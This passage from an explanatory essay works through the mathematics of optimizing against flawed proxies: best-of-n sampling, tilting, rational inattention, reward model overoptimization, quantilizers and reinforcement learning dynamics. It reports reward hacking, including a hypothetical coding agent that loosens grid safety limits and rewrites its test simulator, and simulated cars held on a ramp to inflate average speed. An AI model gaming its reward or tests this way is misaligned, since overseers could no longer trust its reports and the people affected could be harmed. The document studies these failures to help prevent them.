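The same thing happens with tilting, on a different scale. If the rare strategy has utility 1 and everything else has utility 0, the strategy's probability is 10 percent at β = 7.0, 50 percent at 9.2 and 90 percent at 11.4. If its utility is 10, these values of β are ten times smaller, so the probability rises from 10 to 90 percent between 0.7 and 1.14. How sudden the change looks depends on the units of utility as well as on the axis.

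An average score can fail to show that behavior is about to change. Beirami and colleagues prove that the best of n draws beats a fresh draw from the base policy with probability at most n/(n + 1), since the fresh draw has one chance in n + 1 of being the best. When ties are rare, the probability is close to this limit, so the best of 99 draws wins about 99 percent of the time. More draws can barely raise that win rate, even though the selected draw uses the rare strategy only 1 percent of the time.

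A tester who runs best-of-100 twenty times has an 82 percent chance of never seeing the rare strategy. With 300 runs, or 30,000 draws in total, the tester has a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears in about 1 percent of a few thousand runs, the formula predicts that it will usually be selected once the budget reaches several thousand draws per run. Small-budget tests can therefore forecast large-budget behavior in this setting, provided that testers run enough of them and record unusual results as well as the average.

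### A jump that survives on any axis

So far the base policy has stayed fixed while the budget grew. If the base policy is instead chosen to be the best one for each budget, behavior can make a true jump as the budget grows.

In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay describe a traveler who can take a red bus, a blue bus or a train. Suppose exactly one of the buses is fast, with equal probability. The fast bus is worth 1, the slow bus 0 and the train 0.7. She can learn about the buses by checking schedules or asking people, but each nat of information reduces her payoff by 1/β. This is a problem of rational inattention, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims introduced, in which people choose what to learn as well as what to do.

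The mutual information between the state of the world and her action measures her information. It is the KL divergence between what she does in a given state and what she does on average, averaged over the states. It is zero if she always takes the train and log 2, or one bit, if she always catches the fast bus.

Her policy in each state is a tilted version of a base policy. Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, explain that the best base policy is simply her average behavior over all states. To find it, let w be the base probability of the train. The buses are alike, so each gets (1 − w)/2. In either state the total in the tilting formula is

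Z = w e<sup>0.7β</sup> + (1 − w)(e<sup>β</sup> + 1)/2,

and her expected utility minus the cost of information is (log Z)/β. Z is a straight line in w, so its highest point is at one end. She should always take the train if e<sup>0.7β</sup> is greater than (e<sup>β</sup> + 1)/2, and never take it if it is smaller. The two sides are equal when

2e<sup>0.7β</sup> = e<sup>β</sup> + 1,

which happens at β ≈ 1.80. Below that value she takes the train every time, and above it she never does. The next table compares this with tilting from a fixed base policy that gives each option one third.

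| | Train | Fast bus | Slow bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed base, β = 1.7 | 33.7% | 56.1% | 10.2% |
| Fixed base, β = 1.9 | 33.0% | 58.3% | 8.7% |
| Best base, β = 1.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Best base, β = 1.9 | 0% | 87.0% | 13.0% |

The derivation assumed that she treats the buses alike. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2018) provides a test that doesn't need this assumption. For each option, the test divides e<sup>βU</sup> by Z in each state and averages the results over the states. A policy is optimal exactly when this average is 1 for every option it uses and at most 1 for every option it leaves out. For a traveler who always takes the train, the average for either bus is (e<sup>β</sup> + 1)/(2e<sup>0.7β</sup>), which exceeds 1 once β passes 1.80. For one who only takes buses, the average for the train is the reciprocal, which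 exceeds 1 when β is below 1.80, so both cases give the same threshold.

Genewein and Braun studied the same payoffs and found the change numerically at 1/β ≈ 0.55, where their program gave all three options equal probability. The equal split is probably an effect of how the program searches, because at the exact threshold every mixture of train and buses is equally good.

The traveler's utility minus her information cost is continuous at the threshold. Just above it, she catches the fast bus 86 percent of the time, which raises her average utility from 0.70 to 0.86, but her information cost also rises from zero to 0.16. Someone who tracked only the difference would see a slight bend in the curve, even though her behavior had changed completely.

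### How far the jump generalizes

The jump doesn't require equal odds. Suppose she thinks the red bus is the fast one with probability 60 percent. By the test of Caplin and colleagues, she always takes the train until β is about 0.91, and then begins to take the red bus occasionally. Part of the change is now gradual, but the jump still happens at β = 1.80. Just below that value she takes the train 72 percent of the time. Just above it she never takes the train, and she takes the blue bus, which she had never taken before, 36 percent of the time.

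The jump depends on her paying a price for information. Suppose instead that information is free up to a fixed capacity and unavailable beyond it. With no capacity she always takes the train, and with 0.41 bits she can follow the bus policy from just above the threshold. With 0.2 bits, the best she can do is follow the bus policy on about half the days and take the train on the rest. The train's share falls steadily from 100 percent to zero as her capacity grows. Matějka and McKay note that price and capacity lead to the same formula in any single problem, but are not equivalent when the problem changes. The same goal and options can therefore give a jump or a smooth decline, depending on which quantity counts as the budget.

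At the threshold of 1.80, the traveler goes from ignoring the buses to choosing between them, but she still often makes mistakes. The ideal policy catches the fast bus every time, while she reaches 99 percent only at β = 4.6.

With two states, the agent never needs all three options at once. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) generalizes this to a broad class of information costs, showing that with n states, some optimal policy uses at most n actions. With more states, behavior can change gradually. Caplin and colleagues give an example with one safe option worth 5.5 and five risky ones, each worth 10 or 0 with equal probability. When the information cost is very high, the agent always takes the safe option. As it falls, the agent mixes in the risky options, then drops the safe one, and finally brings it back.

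An agent that knows almost nothing takes the safe option to avoid having to learn. The option returns once the agent knows almost everything, but only when all five risky options turn out to be worthless, which happens 3 percent of the time. So a strategy that disappears as the budget grows may reappear when the budget grows further.

Genewein and Braun see the safe option as a kind of abstraction, because the agent treats different situations as the same. Genewein and colleagues extended the idea to a shop that recommends a second item to each customer. The best specific suggestion is worth 3, such as coffee capsules for someone who has bought a coffee machine. The bestseller in the right category is worth 2.2, and the bestseller in a broader department is worth 1.6. As β rises, the shop moves from general recommendations to specific ones through a series of plateaus with sharp transitions.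 Along a plateau, it keeps the same set of recommendations and matches them to customers increasingly reliably. Behavior on one plateau is therefore poor evidence about the next, though it is good evidence about the rest of the same plateau.

Information costs can also break ties between equally good options. In another of Genewein and Braun's examples, an agent colors cells in a three-by-three grid. Nine patterns get the top score in the first task, and 126 do in the second, including those nine. Even with a high β, the agent uses only the shared nine in both tasks, because then it doesn't have to tell the tasks apart. Without the information cost, it could have picked any of the 126 in the second task.

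Two assumptions limit how well these results predict the behavior of real agents. Genewein and Braun leave out the resources the designer needs to find the best base policy, and their results depend on measuring information by mutual information. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) describes tests for whether people's choices fit optimal learning under some cost of information, and those tests allow for many other cost functions. The jump occurs in a system that a person or learning process redesigns for each budget. A trained model that stays the same while its user draws more samples has a fixed base policy, so its probabilities change smoothly.

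### What more samples can't reach

Tilting multiplies base probabilities, so an option with a base probability of zero stays at zero for every β. Best-of-n has the same limit because it can only return something the base policy produced. Researchers call the range of options a base policy can produce its coverage. If the best strategy lies outside that coverage, increasing n leads to the best option within it, and the score levels off below the ideal.

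An optimized base policy can itself create such gaps. In an example from Caplin and colleagues, a shopper chooses among ten products, exactly one of which is good, and some are likelier than others to be the good one. At one level of difficulty in getting information, the shopper considers only the three likeliest products and never buys any of the other seven, although one of those is the good product 45 percent of the time. If information then became easier to get, the shopper would need a new base policy to start buying any of the seven, because no increase in β would be enough under the old one.

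In practice a tiny probability can be as bad as zero. Suppose the only solution is one particular text of 1,000 tokens, and the base policy gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 when the text so far is correct. The text then comes up about once in 23,000 draws. If each token has a probability of 0.9 instead, it comes up about once in 10<sup>46</sup>. (Most real problems have many acceptable solutions, which improves the odds.) No one can distinguish the second case from zero by drawing samples. After N draws without a success, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that the probability is below about 3/N.

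Selecting in smaller steps can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. Suppose the rare strategy has four steps, and the base policy gets each one right a tenth of the time. Choosing among complete attempts takes about 6,900 draws for an even chance of success. If the agent can score each step on its own, it can draw several versions of a step and keep the best before moving to the next. About 18 draws per step then give an even chance of getting all four right. Beirami and colleagues report that selecting text block by block in this way generally achieves similar results with an n about ten times smaller. The agent must be able to judge unfinished work, and every step must still have some chance of being drawn.

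## When the score is an imperfect stand-in for the goal

Suppose a program answers exam questions and an automatic grader scores its answers. The quality of each answer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the grader normally reports it exactly. But one answer in a hundred triggers a bug that adds a bonus unrelated to quality. The bonuses range from ten points to many millions, so when two answers both trigger the bug, the one with the larger bonus almost always scores higher. The program draws n answers and submits the highest-scoring one.

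| Draws | Chance that the submitted answer triggered the bug | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.82 |
| 14 | 13% | 0.88 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.50 |

With a few draws, the program mostly compares answers that the grader has scored correctly. With many draws, at least one answer has probably triggered the bug, and the program picks that one. The picked answer's average score (the proxy reward) rises with every extra draw, while its average quality (the true reward) peaks at 14 draws and then falls back to the level of a random answer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

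### Light and heavy tails

Many errors do less damage than this bug. Write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error independent of it. If both are normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance, the expected true value of an answer with score t is t/2. More generally, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives

E[V | U = t] = t × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

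When the true value V and the score's error have equal variances, the draw with the highest score out of 100 has an average score of 3.5 and an average true value of 1.8, measured in standard deviations of V. For 10,000 draws, the averages are 5.4 and 2.7. The average score is twice the average true value however many draws there are, but selecting from more draws still raises the average true value.

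More selection eventually stops helping if the error has a heavy tail. A tail is heavy if the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for an optimizer that accepts any answer scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the expected true value of an accepted answer returns to the average for all answers. The proof assumes that the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value does.

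For example, let the true value V be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the chance of an error above x be 1/x³ for x above 1. An error above 10 occurs once in a thousand answers, but a true value above 10 occurs about once in 10<sup>23</sup>. Nearly every score above 10 therefore comes from a large error, and a large error is not evidence of quality. The expected true value is about 0.3 for answers that score above 10 and 0.03 for those above 100.

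Kwa and colleagues prove that the expected true value instead grows without limit as the threshold rises if the error's tail is light enough, the error is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit.

They also checked which case applies to two reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They used each one to score 30,000 random strings, and used the larger one to score another 16,000 texts that a language model had written. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. A targeted search for high-scoring strings found nothing that would let a policy raise its score much without moving far from its base model. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out a heavy tail.

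If light-tailed errors were also independent of true value, true reward should keep rising, yet earlier experiments had found that it falls. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true value. Suppose the grader scores most answers exactly but adds normal noise, with a standard deviation of 2, to any answer whose true value is between −1 and 1. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Even so, an extremely high score almost always belongs to a mediocre answer with a lucky error. As the threshold rises, the expected true value approaches 1, the most a mediocre answer can be worth. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the better mediocre answers need less luck, so they dominate.)

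### The gold-model experiment

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran the earlier experiments in 2022. Measuring how true reward changes under heavy optimization would require a huge number of human judgments, so they used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters instead of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

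Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and let R be the gain in gold reward over that policy. The curves that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* fitted are

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = e<sup>a/b − 1</sup> and its height is b times that distance. Beyond the peak, the best-of-n curve returns to its starting level at four times the peak's KL divergence, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at about 7.4 times.

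The KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, so performance on the actual goal can decline very slowly as n increases. The next table uses the best-of-n curve with made-up constants, a = 1 and b = 0.2.

| Draws | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 0 |

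The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Nobody has tested it anywhere near the last row of the table. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite.

These curves are averages over many questions, and single questions behave less smoothly. One question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34, and it was still the winner at n = 1,000. By n = 3,000 an answer about boreholes had replaced it, and by n = 30,000 one about potholes had the best gold score of all, 0.55. A tester who looked only between n = 100 and n = 1,000 would have thought the choice had settled.

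The researchers attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy can't explain the decline, because true reward would then always rise with the proxy.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so true reward fell less steeply. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher true reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimization, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is some evidence against the idea that a more capable policy exploits a flawed score sooner, though the researchers compared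 only two sizes. They also warned that the curves might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

During these runs, the proxy reward kept rising after the gold reward had peaked. The optimizer pursued the proxy in the same way before and after the peak, whose location depends on how the two rewards are related. If two teams judged the same run by different standards, they could put the peak at different budgets, or one team could find no peak at all. So the peak isn't a threshold between limited and ideal pursuit of the fixed goal, which is the proxy. In the exam example, ideal pursuit means submitting the answer with the largest bonus, and at 14 draws the program is still far from doing so.

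### One turning point or several

If true reward rises and then falls, a designer would want to know whether the first peak is also the highest. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) set out to prove that it is, for a family of methods that includes best-of-n and tilting. They call the budget at the peak the hacking threshold. They assume that a larger budget always shifts probability toward higher proxy scores, in a precise sense that best-of-n satisfies. Under this assumption, their theorem is that the expected value of any bounded true reward has at most one turning point, so it always rises, always falls, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

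The theorem is too broad as stated. If the exam grader's bug always adds exactly 10 points, all the answers that trigger it still outrank all the others, but they are now ranked correctly among themselves. True reward then changes direction twice, with average quality rising to 0.88 at 15 draws, falling to 0.70 at about 175 and climbing back to 0.90 at 1,000. It recovers because the program is by then choosing the best of about ten answers that triggered the bug. The proof fails because it applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with the budget.

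A narrower version holds for best-of-n. If true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, then expected true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. This covers the most familiar kind of reward hacking, where true reward rises with the score up to a point and then falls. The grader with the fixed bonus doesn't meet this condition, because quality rises with the score, drops where the bonus begins, and then rises again.

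With a single peak, finding the best budget is a simple calculation. Let r(u) be the average true reward of answers at proxy percentile u, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The best n solves

∫ r(u) (1 + n log u) u<sup>n−1</sup> du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1,

which is the point where the expected true reward stops rising. Khalaf and colleagues use this equation to set n, after measuring the true reward on a sample of answers. They do the same for soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and then picks among them with tilted probabilities instead of always taking the top one.

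One test used a proxy built to agree with the true reward except among the top-scoring answers, where it reversed the order. Even when this affected only the top 5 percent, a well-chosen amount of tilting gave about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 draws onward. A more realistic test used small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons from a larger model, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where true reward would otherwise have peaked and then fallen, the method avoided the fall. But the equation requires measurements of the true reward, so a designer who has only the proxy can't use it.

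### Comparisons and divergence together

A learned proxy depends on the number of comparisons used to train it, which makes training data a second budget. Aouad and colleagues ask how the gain in true reward depends on both. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The designer has M comparisons between pairs of responses and allows a KL divergence of K. They prove that

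gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

One part of the minimum holds because a policy within K nats of a base policy that is independent of the rewards can't raise the average of a normally distributed reward by more than σ√(2K). The other part comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the designer has learned nothing about the rest, so the policy can do no better than choose the best relevant response among those 2M. The expected maximum of N normal variables grows only like √(2 log N), so the data enters through a logarithm.

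If p = 1 and K is large, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8σ, and 300,000 allow at most 5.2σ. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the upper bound by 37 percent. A designer can get within a constant factor of this bound by comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses. The factor is √2 when both budgets are large.

To match the two budgets, K should therefore grow like log(pM). A smaller divergence leaves some of the data unused, and a larger one can't raise the ceiling.

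The experiments updated the gold-model design, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward at any value of n.

For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0 percent for a curve in log M, 80.3 percent for one in √M and 57.1 percent for a straight line. The two larger proxies gave fits of 97 to 99 percent without label errors. Realistic label errors lowered the fits to about 95 or 96 percent, and for the smallest proxy, log M then fit slightly better than √(log M).

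The evidence is therefore strong for slow, roughly logarithmic growth but weaker for the square root. The experiments also test only the data half of the law, because they choose the best n for each proxy instead of varying K and M together.

The theory's guarantee uses a calibrated proxy, which scores each response by its expected true reward given all the comparisons. Any rise in such a proxy's expected score is an equal rise in expected true reward, so the theory does not predict that true reward falls when K is too large. The extra divergence is wasteful but harmless. In the exam example, a calibrated grader would account for the bug and mark down any score above 1. The declines that Gao and his colleagues measured therefore suggest that their proxies were badly calibrated for the answers that optimization selected.

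### How much a capable agent must be told

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that the more capable an agent is, the more information it needs about the designer's goal. It gives the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The agent's proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated tests. An incompetent agent achieves nothing, and the grid runs as before. A very capable agent notices that most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the safety limits that trigger them and rewrites the simulator so that its code passes the tests. These changes are likely to cause a catastrophic blackout.

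Their main theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment and maximizes the proxy exactly. To achieve an average true reward of at least v, the proxy must contain at least

D / α bits of information about the true reward.

The attainability α is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that lands heads with probability ε. ε measures how well an agent does when it optimizes a goal unrelated to the designer's, so it is close to zero if such an agent nearly always ruins things.

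α is in the denominator because the designer must plan for outcomes that turn out to be impossible. If each acceptable outcome is possible in only one environment out of a million, the proxy must also identify acceptable outcomes for all the other environments.

If v = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and α is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The largest experiment by Aouad and colleagues used 300,000 comparisons, whose labels supply at most one bit each. The requirement is more than ten times that, but a large company could easily meet it. Marklund and colleagues get a much larger figure by supposing that specifying a single safe outcome takes terabytes, and that a designer needs millions or billions of them.

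The right size for the figure depends mainly on what counts as an outcome. The theorem assumes that true rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one blackout is bad is no evidence about a nearly identical one. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes that have the same reward, so α becomes the attainability of a group. They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable in the same environments, so a group would be no easier to attain than one of its members.

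That argument seems weak for the groups that matter most. An agent can't reliably bring about one exact history of a power grid, but it can probably bring about some history in which the grid runs much as it did yesterday. If a capable agent can attain a group like this with probability 0.9, the bound in the example falls from 4 million bits to 4.4 bits. When the bound is low, the theorem gives no reason to think a short description of the goal would be unsafe, but it doesn't prove that one would be safe.

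The theorem also assumes that what the designer wants is independent of what is attainable. Real designers mostly want things that resemble the world they live in, which is partly why they can describe their wishes briefly. Finally, the theorem assumes that the designer fixes the proxy in advance. Marklund and colleagues themselves recommend that agents keep learning about people's preferences as they act, which would relax this assumption.

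Their result about weaker agents needs fewer assumptions. They consider agents that maximize the proxy minus a penalty for diverging from a base policy that knows nothing about the environment or the goal. However few bits of information the designer can provide, some combination of proxy and penalty does better than the base policy, as long as some of that policy's choices are better than others. So a little information about the goal helps an agent that optimizes gently, even if it would be disastrous for one that optimizes without limit.

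### Limiting the budget

The simplest response to a flawed proxy is to stop early. Gao and his colleagues found that a penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning had about the same effect on gold reward as stopping sooner. The penalty didn't improve the gold reward at a given divergence, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. Another option is to collect new comparisons and retrain the proxy during the run. Under their formula, dividing the same total distance d among k proxies adds b d log k to the final gold reward, if the constants stay the same and the distances are additive.

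A cap on KL divergence offers no protection if the proxy has a heavy tail. Suppose that under the base policy, the chance of a score above x is 1/x³, so a score above a million has probability 10<sup>−18</sup>. Another policy could raise that probability to one in 100,000 and otherwise behave exactly like the base policy. Its average score would rise by about 10 or more, but its KL divergence would be only 0.0003 nats. If scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.024. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score and any cap above zero, some policy within the cap achieves an arbitrarily high average score, and that the true value may barely improve if it has a light tail.

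Training won't necessarily find such a policy, and a designer can rule it out by limiting the score to a fixed range. But this limit can create a new flaw. Profits in financial markets are heavy-tailed, for example, so a trading agent with a reward limited this way could get the same score for a large loss as for a ruinous one, and have no incentive to avoid the worse one.

Quantilizers limit how much more likely any action can become than it was under a base distribution. Jessica Taylor proposed them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as a safer alternative to agents that maximize expected utility. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that ranks actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, so a 10 percent quantilizer picks from the top tenth.

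The quantilizer multiplies the probability of each action in the top fraction q by 1/q and drops the rest. So for any nonnegative cost, if the base policy's expected cost is C, the quantilizer's is at most C/q. This holds even if the designer forgot to include the cost in the score.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an agent told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose the base distribution consists of strategies that human traders use, and one in a million would crash the market. If those strategies are also the most profitable, a maximizer will certainly choose one. A 1 percent quantilizer will choose one with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

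Best-of-n has the same kind of guarantee, because it never makes an output more than n times as likely as it is under the base policy. The best of 100 draws therefore has the same cost bound as a 1 percent quantilizer. By contrast, the policy that exploited the heavy tail made some outputs 10 trillion times as likely, even though its KL divergence from the base policy was very small.

In the exam example with variable bonuses, 10 percent of the answers a 10 percent quantilizer submits are ones that triggered the bug, exactly ten times the base rate. Its answers have an average quality of 0.91, slightly better than best-of-n's peak of 0.88. But a 1 percent quantilizer submits only answers that triggered the bug, and their average quality is 0.50. The guarantee limits how bad the result can be for a given q, but a designer still needs some idea of how often the score is wrong to choose a good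 q.

According to the summary of Taylor's optimality theorem in *Explained simply quantilizers*, no method can do better than quantilization in the worst case if the designer knows only that the base policy has a limited expected cost. This result depends mainly on the assumption about the base policy. *When to use quantilization* defends that assumption on the ground that people may forget to penalize some failures, but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. This is plausible for routine tasks, but less so when the base policy is a trained model whose mistakes nobody has counted.

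The guarantee also weakens when an agent makes many decisions in a row. If a disaster requires ten particular choices and a 10 percent quantilizer makes each one separately, the disaster can become 10<sup>10</sup> times as likely as under the base policy. Having the quantilizer choose a whole plan at once keeps the factor at 10, but the agent must then rank complete plans before seeing how any of them turn out.

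## More reinforcement learning on one reward

Reinforcement learning changes the policy, whereas best-of-n and quantilizers only choose among the options a base policy produces. The training program samples attempts, scores them, and adjusts the policy to make the high-scoring ones more likely. The next attempts come from the adjusted policy, so early discoveries affect what training finds later.

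### A long wait and a fast switch

Suppose again that the base policy uses some strategy once in 10,000 attempts, and that the strategy scores 1 while everything else scores 0. Training adjusts a single number, the log odds of using the strategy. It follows the standard policy-gradient rule, which moves the number in proportion to how much the expected score would rise. If p is the current probability of the strategy, then

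rate of change of p = p²(1 − p)².

One factor of p(1 − p) is the slope of the expected score, and the other converts a change in log odds into a change in probability. Both factors are tiny at the start of training. The next table lists the training time, in arbitrary units, beside the earlier figures for best-of-n.

| Chance of using the strategy | Best-of-n (draws) | Training (time units) |
|---|---|---|
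| 10% | about 1,050 | 10,004 |
| 50% | about 6,900 | 10,017 |
| 90% | about 23,000 | 10,031 |

The policy barely changes for 10,000 units of training, then switches within 27 units. After 5,000 units, the strategy's probability has only doubled, to about 2 in 10,000. The switch looks sudden even on a linear axis, although the goal, the training procedure and the available options stay the same throughout.

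Most of the language-model experiments below use GRPO, which draws a group of answers to each question and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. It also divides each score's difference from that average by the spread of the group's scores, which gives rare successes more weight. With very large groups, the same calculation gives a wait of about 195 units, followed by a switch that takes 11 units.

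Real training also depends on luck, because it can reinforce a strategy only after that strategy appears in a sample. With 16 questions per step and 16 answers to each, a strategy used in one of every 10,000 answers appears in 2.5 percent of steps, so it takes 40 steps on average to appear for the first time. With 64 answers to each question, it takes about 10.

When two strategies score equally well, training favors the one the model used more often at the start. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified model that picks a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose the model solves a problem by algebra on 30 percent of attempts and by trial and error on 20 percent, and fails on the rest. Training reinforces algebra more often because algebra comes up more often, and in the limit the model uses only algebra. If the designer adds even a tiny penalty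 for KL divergence from the base policy, the two methods instead keep their original ratio, as tied options do under tilting, and end at 60 and 40 percent. Both of these final policies always solve the problem, so they get the same score.

### Running out of harmless improvements

Training on a flawed score often helps at first and does harm later. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this with geometry. For example, a robot might divide its day between mopping, dusting and standing idle. The proxy reward gives 3 points for a full day of mopping and 2 for a full day of dusting, but the owner values the mopping at 2 and the dusting at 3.

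| | Mopping | Dusting | Idle | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 60% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Idle time runs out | 68% | 32% | 0% | 2.68 | 2.32 |
| End of training | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.00 | 2.00 |

At first, the robot raises the proxy fastest by using its idle time to clean, spending four fifths of it on mopping and one fifth on dusting. The owner likes both, so the true reward rises too. Once no idle time is left, the robot can raise the proxy only by replacing dusting with mopping, and the true reward falls.

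The same geometry applies to any finite Markov decision process. A policy determines how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The possible frequencies form a many-sided solid whose corners correspond to policies that never choose at random. Training that always increases the proxy as steeply as possible moves in a straight line until it reaches a face, then turns and follows that face. The proxy rises more slowly after each turn, and the true reward can start falling at any turn.

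How likely this is depends on the angle between the two rewards, measured within the solid. At zero degrees they rank all policies identically, so optimizing the proxy also optimizes the true reward. Below 90 degrees, training a policy that starts away from the faces improves the true reward at first. The angle is about 38 degrees for the robot, but small differences in the proxy can still decide which corner training ends at. If the proxy had given slightly more reward for dusting than for mopping, the robot would have ended up dusting all day, and the true reward would never have fallen.

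The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. A designer who knows that the angle is at most θ can stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behavior drops below sin θ times its initial value. For the robot, sin θ is 0.62, and this gain drops to 0.33 of its initial value when the idle time runs out, so the rule stops training at the peak.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small artificial problems, such as crossing a grid, with randomly generated rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every fall but lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the true reward, depending on the type of problem. It loses reward because it stops training as soon as any reward within the angle θ might start to fall.

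The 19.3 percent is not an estimate for rewards that people design. The researchers raised "optimization pressure" by letting the policy act less randomly, which resembles raising β in the tilting formula, rather than by training for longer. They solved each problem fully at every level of pressure. Applying the account to ordinary training assumes that training follows the steepest route closely enough, which is reasonable for small steps.

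### The car that stopped merging

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) published an early systematic study of larger budgets and flawed rewards, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine proxy rewards for four simulated environments and trained agents on each, mainly varying the size of the agent's neural network. The true reward fell in five cases, and in four of these it fell sharply as the agent switched to a different kind of behavior.

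| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sharp transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic policy | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
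| Epidemic policy | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Atari game | Penalizes shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In the best-known case, the agent controls cars that join a highway from a ramp. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp. This raises the average speed because the cars on the highway greatly outnumber the ones on the ramp. For example, if 20 cars travel at 30 meters per second and one stands still, the average is 28.6, compared with 27 if merging slows everyone to that speed. But the cars on the ramp never finish their trips, so the average commute becomes much longer.

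A flawed proxy did not always lead to such a switch. In the Atari game, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. In the insulin simulation, larger networks gave more insulin, which reduced the patient's risk but made treatment more expensive overall, so the true reward fell even though the agent's strategy stayed the same.

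The transitions are evidence that a larger budget can produce a different kind of behavior, but they don't show one agent switching during a run, because each network size is a separately trained agent. Pan and colleagues varied the number of training steps only in the Atari game, using a proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight. More training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, even though larger networks had done no harm with this kind of proxy. Whether a proxy looks safe can therefore depend on whether the tester increases network size or training steps.

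A positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward gave little protection against hacking. In most of the cases the researchers examined, the two rewards were still positively correlated across an agent's attempts after hacking had begun. The researchers also tried to detect harmful policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Each detector did well on some tasks but little better than chance on at least one.

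### What the starting model contributes

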